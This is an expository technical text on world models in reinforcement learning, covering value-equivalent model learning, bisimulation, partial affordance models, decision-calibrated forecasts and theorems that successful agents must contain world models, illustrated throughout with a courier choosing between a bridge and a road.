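The mismatch between likelihood and reward matters most when a model is too small to capture everything. Suppose the courier's model has room for one more rule. One candidate predicts the colour of the town hall's flag, which otherwise looks like a daily coin toss. This rule improves the log-likelihood by 1 bit a day, or 365 bits a year. The other candidate, that the bridge closes on the day of the fair, improves it by about 3.3 bits a year. Training for likelihood would select the flag rule, although it adds no reward and the fair rule saves 24 in reward every year.

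Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In experiments on a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object, and cart-pole, they limited the size of the models and compared likelihood training with training for value equivalence. Agents using the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when the size limit was tight.

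*Value-aware* training replaces the likelihood with a penalty for getting values wrong. In its basic form, the penalty is the squared difference between the expected value of the next state in the model and in the environment:

penalty = (E_model[V(next state)] − E_environment[V(next state)])²

The best-known program built on a similar idea is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and the best results of its time on Atari video games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One network turns the current state into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward. A third predicts the value and a good policy from each list. In training, MuZero runs its model forward for several steps along a recorded episode. It compares the predicted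 rewards with the real ones, the predicted policies with the results of its own search, and the predicted values with the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. The lists don't have to resemble the game's board or screen.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in such penalties when the model is probabilistic. The expected values in the formula are unknown in practice, so the program draws one next state from the model, takes one from the data, and squares the difference between their values. On average, this adds the variance in value across the model's predicted next states to the penalty, so training can lower the penalty by making the model too certain.

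For example, suppose the bridge really closes with probability 0.3, and the model has to learn a closure probability q. The values are 10 for an open bridge and −20 for a closed one. The squared difference in expected values is 900(q − 0.3)², which is zero at the correct q. The model's variance adds 900q(1 − q), and the sum simplifies to 81 + 360q. This is smallest at q = 0, so training produces a model in which the bridge never closes. The courier then takes the bridge, which is worth 1, instead of the road, which is worth 4. (The variance of the data also enters the penalty, but it doesn't depend on q.)

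To correct this, the program can draw several next states from the model, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it. This is possible because the program can sample its own model any number of times. In the example, subtracting the variance leaves 900(q − 0.3)², and training finds the right probability.

The correction doesn't fully fix MuZero's penalty, which also trains the value estimates. With a probabilistic model, the corrected penalty ensures only that these estimates are right on average over the possible next states, so one state's value may be too high and another's too low. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value estimates separately by a standard method. The original MuZero avoids the flaw because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict a state with an in-between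 value and so give the right expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment.

In tests on small random MDPs, the corrected penalty gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style penalty clearly improved performance on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs. Probabilistic models did better than deterministic ones on the dogs, but a deterministic model did best on the humanoids, so the better type of model seems to depend on the task.

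### When an agent can merge states

Another way to simplify a model is *state aggregation*, which treats several states as one. An agent can merge two states without losing reward if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. This relation is called *bisimulation*. Its definition refers to the groups it produces, so a typical algorithm starts by grouping states with the same rewards, then splits the groups until, for every action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group.

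The two quays are bisimilar, since each gives a reward of 12 and leads home. Once the courier merges them, the ferry leads to "a quay" with probability 1, so the model can no longer be wrong about which quay the ferry reaches. States with the same value are not necessarily bisimilar. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards has the same value as one that gives nothing now and 1 on the next step, but their immediate rewards differ.

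Exact matches are rare, so in practice an agent merges states that are only similar. An argument like the proof of the simulation lemma limits the cost. Suppose that for every action, the rewards of any two merged states differ by at most ε_R, and their probabilities of moving to the various groups differ by at most ε_P in L1 distance. If the merged model uses averages over each group and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy in the merged model loses at most

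2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(1−γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original environment. With γ = 0.9 and both differences at 0.01, this is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 out of a possible 10.

The courier's model without the maintenance schedule can be seen as a bad merger of ten kinds of day. The probability that the bridge is closed is 0 on nine of them and 1 on the other, so ε_P is 2, its largest possible value, and the bound guarantees nothing.

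In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far someone can compress a model without knowing the agent's goals. Their model is a simulated world for testing AI agents before release. The simulation has to produce outcomes with the right probabilities for every sequence of actions, but its internal workings don't have to resemble the real world. It can treat two histories as the same state if they lead to the same probabilities for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. For the maintenance schedule, this leaves ten states once the courier has seen one closure, one for each possible number of days since the last closure.

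Rosas and colleagues show that every model whose state an agent could work out from past actions and outcomes reduces to the *ε-transducer*. Some models need even less memory, but they use "probabilities" that can be negative, which makes their internal states hard to interpret. They conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. A designer has to choose between saving memory, having states that people can understand, and being able to run the model backwards to find the cause of a bad outcome.

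### Modelling only the actions that matter

A model can also leave out actions. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, start from the idea of an *affordance*, a state paired with an action that would do roughly what the agent intends in that state. Picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. Their partial model makes predictions only for affordances.

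Considering fewer actions at each step can make planning much faster. Suppose only one sequence of five actions solves a task. A random search over 10 actions per step needs 100,000 tries on average, while a search over 3 needs 243. But if the shorter list leaves out an action the task requires, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the missing actions a small probability, which their method adapts to the task. They prove that for sequences of length L, their method needs at most about e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best fixed probability, or about 35 times as many for five steps.

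They tested the idea with a language model and a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks on a table close to each other. In the full version, the language model predicted the result of any action the search tried, guided by four examples. In the partial version, it first listed the actions that were possible in the current state, and the search considered only those. The researchers supplied general rules for this step, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A third version used a correct list produced by a program. Each search had a budget of four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs. With three blocks, they were:

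| Version | Simulations to find a reward | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none found in 4 | 40 | not finished in 10 |
| Partial model | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model with a correct list | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model found rewards that the full model missed, but it made slightly more calls to the language model because listing the actions also takes calls. Most of the reduction in calls occurred only when the list was correct.

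With five blocks, the agent earned an average reward of 1.56 in the simulated environment using the partial model and 0.79 using the full model. With seven blocks, it averaged 0.21 with the partial model and −0.84 with the full one. The seven-block result for the partial model comes from only four runs and has a standard deviation of 0.62, so it is hard to tell whether the agent was making progress or just avoiding the full model's mistakes. In a separate test, the search often failed when the list of affordances was wrong, even with a perfect simulator, because accurately predicting what actions do can't make up for leaving out the right action.

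Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that agents which succeed at enough tasks must carry such a partial model, a type of result covered later.

### What happens when the goals change

With all these methods, a model fitted to one set of goals may fail when the goals change. Suppose the customer at the west quay now pays only 2 for a delivery, while the one at the east quay still pays 12. The ferry usually lands at the east quay, so it remains the better choice and is worth 52.1. But in the courier's model it usually lands at the west quay and is worth only 14.2, so the courier takes the road, which is worth 40, and loses 12.1. Training for values under the old rewards left the landing probabilities wrong because the errors didn't affect those values. A model trained to predict where the ferry lands would have had them right. A courier who had merged the quays would be even worse off, since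 the merged model can't represent the difference between the two customers.

MuZero has a related weakness, though the evidence concerns new policies rather than new goals. He et al. trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models' value predictions were accurate over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, even for the agents' own policies. They were also less accurate for sequences of actions that the agents were unlikely to choose. On the two control tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

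MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide its search. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and had the search estimate values by running the learned model forward, planning failed completely on Breakout and on one control task, a simulated moon landing. The guidance usually keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. A new goal may require unfamiliar actions, in which case the guidance could hinder planning.

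*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that a model fitted closely to the states one policy visits is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a problem when the environment changes. A designer who knows the possible goals in advance can train the model on value functions for all of them. However, each added function leaves less freedom to simplify the model, and there is still no guarantee for goals the designer didn't foresee.

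## Acting on forecasts that are right only in some respects

An agent often has to act on someone else's forecast without being able to retrain the model behind it. Suppose the courier now reads a daily closure forecast from the bridge authority. The courier doesn't know how the authority makes its forecasts, but can compare past ones with what happened. The courier may learn from this that the forecasts are right in some respects, but not whether they are right in others.

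### Full calibration

A forecast is *fully calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts, for every probability it gives. The bridge has to close on 5% of the days with a forecast of 0.05, on 15% of the days with a forecast of 0.15, and so on. If f is the forecast and Y is the outcome (1 for a closed bridge, 0 for an open one), this means

E[Y | f = v] = v for every forecast v.

An agent that has only a fully calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than to act as if the forecast were true. The true rate is v across the days with forecast v, so the action that looks best under the forecast is the best one for those days as a group.

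*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that a forecast can be calibrated while ignoring all the evidence. An agent that knows more may therefore still do better. In the town with the maintenance schedule, a forecast of 0.1 every day is fully calibrated, but a courier who knows the schedule does better than one who relies on that forecast.

Calibration is fairly easy to check for a yes-or-no event. If the authority rounds to the nearest tenth, there are only 11 possible forecasts, and each comes up often enough to compare with the outcomes. But if the forecast covers ten possible outcomes, such as which of ten bridges will close, there are 92,378 possible forecasts with the same rounding, and most will rarely come up more than once.

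Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of cases needed to tell a calibrated forecaster from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. They imagine two worlds with the same exponentially long list of very different forecasts. In one, each outcome is drawn afresh from the forecast, so the forecasts are calibrated. In the other, the outcome is drawn only the first time a forecast appears, then repeated whenever that forecast recurs. The records of the two worlds look alike until some forecast appears twice. By the birthday paradox, this takes about √N cases for a list of N forecasts, which is still exponential in the number of possible outcomes.

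Producing calibrated forecasts from scratch can be easier than checking or correcting existing ones, because the forecaster is free to be uninformative. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives a method that picks one of several recent time windows at random each day and reports how often each outcome occurred in it. For d outcomes and a fixed error tolerance ε, the method needs roughly d^(1/ε²) days, which is polynomial in d. But *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are many outcomes, the number of days must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε, so high accuracy remains out of reach.

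### Partial calibration and the worst consistent reality

A weaker guarantee covers only some patterns of error. It uses a set H of *test functions*, each of which assigns a weight h(v) to every forecast v. A forecast is calibrated against H if its weighted errors average zero for every test in the set:

E[h(f) × (Y − f)] = 0.

If the only test gives every forecast a weight of 1, the forecasts just have to be right on average. If a test gives a weight of 1 to forecasts in some range and 0 to all others, the forecasts have to be right on average within that range. If H contains every possible test, the forecasts have to be fully calibrated.

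Suppose the authority's forecasts are 0.05 and 0.35, equally often, and the true closure rates on those days are 0.25 and 0.15. Both averages are 0.2, so the forecasts are unbiased overall. But a courier who trusts them makes the worse choice every day. On days with the lower forecast, the courier takes the bridge, which is worth 2.5, instead of the road, which is worth 4. On the other days, the courier takes the road when the bridge would be worth 5.5. The courier averages 3.25, less than the 4 from ignoring the forecasts and always taking the road.

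Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out how a cautious agent should use forecasts like these. They describe a possible reality by a function q, where q(v) is the true rate when the forecast is v. A reality is consistent with the guarantee if E[h(f) × (q(f) − f)] = 0 for every test h in H. Adding tests leaves fewer consistent realities, but never rules out the one in which every forecast is exactly right. The agent looks for the rule from forecasts to actions that has the highest expected reward in its worst consistent reality. This approach applies maximin, which a later section covers.

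Let val(p) be the expected reward of the best action when the true rate is p. For the courier, this is the larger of 10 − 30p and 4. Their solution first finds q\*, the consistent reality with the lowest average val(q(f)). This is the reality in which an agent who knew the true rates would earn least. The solution then chooses the best action for q\*(v) instead of for the forecast v. This order works because rewards are linear in the outcome, so the most a rule can guarantee equals the least that an agent who knew the true rates could earn.

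To find q\*, the method gives each test hᵢ a multiplier λᵢ, which measures how much that test restricts the worst case. For each forecast v, q\*(v) is then the p that minimises

val(p) + p × Σ λᵢhᵢ(v).

Once a program has the multipliers, it can solve this small problem for each forecast as it arrives.

In the courier's case, the only test is that the forecasts are right on average. The function val is convex, so an informed agent gains from any variation in the true rates. In the worst reality, the closure rate is therefore 0.2 whatever the forecast, so the cautious courier ignores the individual forecasts and acts on their average.

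At a rate of exactly 0.2, the bridge and the road are both worth 4, but the courier has to choose the same one every day to be sure of earning 4 in every consistent reality. Switching between them according to the forecast could earn as little as 1, if the bridge closes on 40% of the days with the lower forecast and never on the others. Preciado (2026) notes in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* that extra conditions apply when recovering a policy from the worst reality.

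### When the cautious rule is to trust the forecast

A forecast has *decision calibration* if, for each action, it is right on average over the cases in which it leads to that action. The courier takes the bridge when the forecast is below 0.2 and the road when it is above 0.2, so only two tests are needed, one for each range. The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.35 fail both tests.

Now suppose the forecast is 0.05 on half the days, when the true rate is 0.15, and 0.15 on the other half, when the true rate is 0.05. Each forecast is wrong, but the bridge looks like the right choice under both, and the average forecast and the average true rate on those days are both 0.1. The courier expects 8.5 and gets 5.5 on the first kind of day, and expects 5.5 and gets 8.5 on the second. The average is 7, as predicted, and the bridge is the right choice every day.

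Kiyani and colleagues prove that with decision calibration, the cautious rule is to trust the forecast, and they explain why in the 2026 conference version of their paper. Because rewards are linear, an action's average reward on the days when the forecast recommends it depends only on the average true rate on those days. Decision calibration fixes this average, so an agent that trusts the forecast earns the same in every consistent reality. Another rule might earn more in some of these realities, but it can't guarantee more, because no rule beats trusting the forecast in the reality where every forecast is exactly right.

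This result still holds if the forecast passes further tests. The same forecast can also serve several agents with different goals if it passes the tests for each agent's decisions.

The result concerns the worst case and is weaker than what full calibration offers. Suppose the forecasts are 0.15 and 0.19, equally often, and the true rates are 0.34 and 0. The courier takes the bridge every day and earns the predicted average of 4.9. Taking the road on days with a forecast of 0.15 would earn an average of 7, but the courier cannot learn this from decision calibration. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced the idea in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, likewise warn that it guarantees only average losses, not the losses from individual decisions.

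Decision calibration can also be stricter than an agent needs. The road is worth 4 whether or not the bridge is open, so forecast errors on road days can't change what a trusting courier earns. Preciado uses a weaker condition that weights each error by its effect on the reward of the chosen plan. Like value equivalence, this condition allows errors that don't affect the agent's calculations.

Zhao and colleagues also give a method for correcting a forecaster. It searches for a way to divide the forecasts among K actions that reveals a large average error, shifts the forecasts in each group to remove that error, and repeats. It needs an amount of data polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes, and the corrections don't make the forecasts less accurate overall. In a test on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, a hospital using the uncorrected forecasts to decide whom to treat would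 have suffered much larger losses than the forecasts implied. After correction, the predicted and actual losses almost matched. In tests with randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was knowing the losses in advance.

Searching for the worst calibration error is the hard part. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can check decision calibration for all two-action problems at once. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search but do not prove that it finds the worst error. The task is easier when the designer knows which decisions matter. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives a method for making forecasts that are unbiased on any chosen list of events. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the list and the number of quantities forecast.

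Real forecasts pass such tests only approximately. Suppose that for each action, the average error on the days when the forecast recommends it, multiplied by the share of such days, is at most ε. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the reward guaranteed by trusting the forecast is then at most mLε below the reward guaranteed by the best cautious rule, where m is the number of actions and L is the largest effect of the outcome on reward. For the courier, with m = 2, L = 30 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.6 per trip.

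### What caution costs when nothing has changed

Kiyani and colleagues compared the cautious rule with trusting the forecast on two public datasets. In one, an operator chooses a staffing level of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 after seeing a forecast of the day's bicycle rentals. In the other, an investor chooses a level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 after seeing a forecast of house values. They scaled the outcomes to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.9 times the level times the scaled outcome, minus a cost that rises with the level.

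The forecasters were small neural networks trained to minimise squared error. If training converges, such a network passes the test h(v) = v, meaning that its errors average zero when weighted by the forecast itself. This guarantee requires no extra training, but it is weak for low forecasts. If the courier's forecasts of 0.05 and 0.35 had passed only this test, the bridge could have been closed on every day with a forecast of 0.05, as long as the closure rate on days with a forecast of 0.35 was about 0.21.

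The researchers measured average reward on ordinary test data and on two artificial shifts. Each shift changed the outcomes to lower one rule's reward as much as possible while still passing the test.

| Test data | Bicycles: trusting | Bicycles: cautious | Houses: trusting | Houses: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst shift for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
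| Worst shift for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Without a shift, caution reduced the reward by about 2% on bicycles and 4% on houses. Under the shift designed to hurt the trusting rule, caution increased it by about 5% and 7%. If these were the only two possibilities, an agent should choose the cautious rule only if it gave the shift a probability above about 37% for bicycles or 45% for houses. The experiments don't show how often real changes resemble these worst cases. The housing test also has effectively only two actions, because the highest investment level is never the best choice at the costs used.

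### Where the guarantee stops

Forecasts that are decision-calibrated for one set of options and rewards may not be for another. Suppose the courier gets forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 equally often, but the true rates are reversed, and the neighbour again offers a lift worth 6.7. The courier takes the bridge when the forecast is 0.05, although it is then worth only 5.5, and takes the lift when the forecast is 0.15, although the bridge would then be worth 8.5. The average is 6.1, less than the 7 from taking the bridge every day. Without the lift, the courier would take the bridge on all these days and the forecast errors would cancel, but the lift changes the courier's choice on only the days with the higher forecast, so they no longer do.

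Errors may also not cancel when the stakes vary. Suppose the forecast probability that the bridge is closed is always 0.1, but the true rate is 0.15 on days with urgent parcels and 0.05 on other days, equally often. If a closed bridge gives −40 on urgent days instead of −20, the courier takes the bridge every day and expects an average of 6, but gets 5.5. On urgent days the bridge is worth only 2.5, so the road would be better. Preciado gives a similar example from control, where the effect of an error depends on the system's history. Testing the forecasts separately on urgent days would reveal the problem.

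The theory also assumes that rewards are linear in the forecast quantities, which excludes, for example, an agent that dislikes variable outcomes. Sometimes the forecaster can fix this by predicting more quantities. Preciado handles a quadratic cost by forecasting both a disturbance and its square. But this can greatly increase the number of quantities to forecast. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that if the agent always takes the action that looks best, the data needed to check decision calibration grows at least with the square root of that number.

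Forecasts calibrated on past data may become miscalibrated if some kinds of day become more common, even if the closure rate for each forecast stays the same. Take the forecasts of 0.15 and 0.19, for which the true closure rates are 0.34 and 0. If days with the 0.15 forecast grow from half of all days to four fifths, the bridge averages 1.8, which is less than the road's 4, although the forecasts imply that the bridge averages 5.3.

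Preciado shows how to prepare for a stated range of such changes by adding tests that reweight the days. In a simulated study with 240 contexts, covering the whole range took three extra tests, and two removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error in predicted reward. In a separate simulation, however, correcting the forecasts with tests designed around decisions cut costs by 2.6%, less than the 3.2% from a general-purpose correction of the same size.

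These extra tests don't help if the agent's own actions change the outcomes. Suppose a delivery company's records show that a bridge closes on 10% of days, but the records come from a time when its vans took the road instead. The company then sends its whole fleet over the bridge, and the extra weight raises the closure rate to 30%. Each bridge trip is now worth 1 on average instead of the predicted 7. Preciado's guarantees exclude this case because they require the controller and the probabilities of outcomes in each context to be the same as when the forecasts were tested.

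## What success across many tasks and environments shows about an agent's model

A single good choice between the bridge and the road shows only which side of the cutoff the courier's estimate is on. If the courier also chooses well when the options or the town change, those choices reveal more about the estimate, because each new situation has a different cutoff. Several theorems use this idea to show that an agent that succeeds in a wide enough range of situations must have an accurate model of its environment. They apply even to *model-free* agents, which learn how to act without building an explicit model.

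### Regulators and their models

The best-known early result of this kind is the *good regulator theorem*. A regulator keeps something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, and concluded that designers should always start by building a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem proves less than this. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action instead of choosing at random. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to actions as a model. But the mapping may give the same action for every state, in which case it holds no information about the system.

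Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a version that covers all deterministic regulators by changing what counts as a model. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. For each internal state of the thermostat, an observer can list the states the room might be in while regulation lasts, and treat the list as the thermostat's belief about the room. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently, in that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every room state that the old list and the reading allow.

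The same theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is a single list that stays the same however complicated the door's movements are, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore accept that some regulators have only trivial models, and they don't advise designers to start with a model. They also regard the model as partly the observer's, because the observer decides what the system is supposed to achieve.

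The *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a stricter result from control engineering. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) puts it, under suitable conditions a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, if a ship's fins keep it perfectly level in regular waves, its roll sensor reads zero, yet the fins still have to move in time with the waves. The sensor can't supply that rhythm, so the controller has to generate it. The principle thus identifies a real mechanism inside the controller, but only for perfect regulation, and the mechanism copies the disturbance rather than the whole environment.

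### Success when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, where each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. An *intervention* changes the environment by altering a variable from outside, for example by forcing it to a fixed value. The agent knows which intervention has happened and chooses a policy for it. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is low under a large enough set of interventions, an observer who knows the agent's goal can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies alone.

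The method is to find the point at which the best action changes. Suppose the bridge closes with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. An experimenter forces it shut with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so the total closure probability is q + (1 − q)p. As q rises from zero, an optimal courier who knows q switches to the road when this total passes 0.2. If the switch comes at q = 1/9, p is 0.1.

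Interventions can also reveal what causes what. The signal lamp from earlier is red exactly when the bridge is closed, but you can't tell from records of the two whether the lamp indicates closures or controls the barrier. Now someone jams the lamp on red. If the lamp only indicates closures, the closure probability is still 0.1 and the courier should take the bridge. If it controls the barrier, the bridge is closed and the courier should take the road. A courier who reliably makes the right choice after such changes must have a model in which the causal arrow between lamp and bridge points the right way.

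For an optimal agent, the recovered model is exact and includes every variable that influences the reward. For an agent with a small regret in each changed environment, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The recovery theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the outcomes and not their average. Such a variable never affects the best action, so the observer cannot detect it from the policy.

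The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, such as classifying images or the courier's daily choice of route. It excludes most MDPs, where an action changes the state in which the agent makes its next decision.

### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents whose actions change the environment. They use an MDP with goals instead of rewards. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves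 it at least 72% of the time.

The proof relies on goals that offer two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, a tester might ask the courier either to raise a red flag and then find the bridge closed at most 4 times in 50 attempts, or to raise a blue flag and then find it closed more than 4 times. The courier can't influence how often the bridge closes, so its chance of success depends only on which flag it raises. With a closure probability of 0.1, the chance of at most 4 closures is 43%, so an optimal courier raises the blue flag. If the tester changes the limit from 4 to 5, the chance rises to 62% and the courier raises the red flag. The switch at 5 out of 50 gives an estimate of 0.1 for the closure probability. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the tester can recover the whole table of transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

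An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. With δ = 0.5, the courier may raise the wrong flag only if that flag has at least half the right one's chance of success. This can happen at 4, where the chances are 43% and 57%, and at 5, where they are 62% and 38%, but not at 3 or 6, where one flag has about three times the chance of the other. The switch therefore comes at 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

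In general, if P is the true transition probability and P̂ the recovered one, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt at the bridge takes two sub-goals and the flag takes one, so 50 attempts correspond to a depth of 101. For P = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.18/90), or about 0.045. An agent that maintains a failure rate of 0.9 up to a depth of 901 must have an equally accurate model.

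This inference requires the agent to pursue goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy puts no limits on the individual transition probabilities if the agent is *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the state it wants. If two bridges are equally likely to be closed, either choice is optimal for a courier who only wants to get across in the next step, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99.

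To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data. They then recovered a model from each agent's choices, using a simplified set of goals. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

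| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition of a limited failure rate on every goal. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with low average regret, but the size of the errors is hard to judge. If the average error covers all 20 possible next states, as the definition suggests, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05. Only the models recovered from agents trained for about 4,000 steps or more had a lower error.

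These agents were also model-based. Each estimated a transition table from its training data and chose its actions by planning with that table. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent is known to have, but not that model-free agents acquire one. Errors in the agents' tables probably also explain why deeper goals stopped helping, since the method can't recover a better model than the agent's own.

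### What a successful agent need not know

The bound gives little information about rare transitions. For P = 0.001, with the same depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. Suppose the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing. The chance of no collapse in 50 crossings is 61%, so an optimal agent bets on "no collapses", as it would for any collapse probability below about 1.4%, including zero. Longer goals would distinguish a 1% chance from zero, but an agent that succeeds only at shorter ones may never have learned the difference. The theorem also doesn't account for how bad the rare event would be, since it is based on successes rather than rewards. If a collapse cost the courier 1,000, a 1% chance of it would cost 10 per trip on average, which is more than the bridge is worth.

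An agent can also succeed at every goal without knowing what causes what among things that happen at the same time. The transition table gives the probability of each combination of lamp and bridge on the next morning, which is all an agent needs to plan for any goal in that town. But the table is the same whether the lamp indicates closures or controls the barrier, so the agent may still fail when someone jams the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. The table does include the effects of the agent's own actions, so if jamming the lamp were one of them, the agent would have to know whether the lamp controls the barrier.

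An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much someone learns about an unknown environment from seeing the best policy for one reward function. They assume that the person initially considers every transition table equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that give a fixed action for each state. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

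For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The full transition table has 1,900 free numbers, so 46 bits leave most of it undetermined. The result holds for any reward function that varies across states, and for discounted, finite-time and average rewards. A list of n choices among m actions holds at most n log m bits, so optimal behaviour for one goal is as informative as such a list can be, but it still gives far less information than a full model would.

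### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises can hedge between the two flags, so the tester looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to raise the red one. The failure rate has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error bound of about 0.085 for 50 attempts with P = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, compared with 0.045 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

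Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by using choices between just two sequences, such as finding the bridge closed once or finding it open 22 times in a row. A choice between "at most 4" and "more than 4" closures in 50 attempts involves every possible sequence of open and closed days. With a closure probability of 0.1, an optimal courier prefers the single closure to 22 open days, since 0.9²² is 0.098. With 21 open days instead of 22, the courier prefers the open days, since 0.9²¹ is 0.109. These two choices place the closure probability between about 0.099 and 0.103. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

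Cifuentes points out that the theorem, when extended to hidden states, holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart. Its goals still refer to the true states, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so it can move at random and eventually reach any state. Only the initial choice between the two options requires knowledge. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

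*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this oddity by testing predictions of future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a certain event will follow a given sequence of actions. The paper also requires low regret only on average across the tests, not on each one. This weaker condition is informative only when enough of the bets are lopsided. If an event has a 51% chance, an agent that always bets against it wins only about 4% less often than the best possible agent. If the event has a 90% chance, the same mistake makes it win 89% less often. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent gets most of the lopsided bets right, but it reveals little about the nearly even ones.

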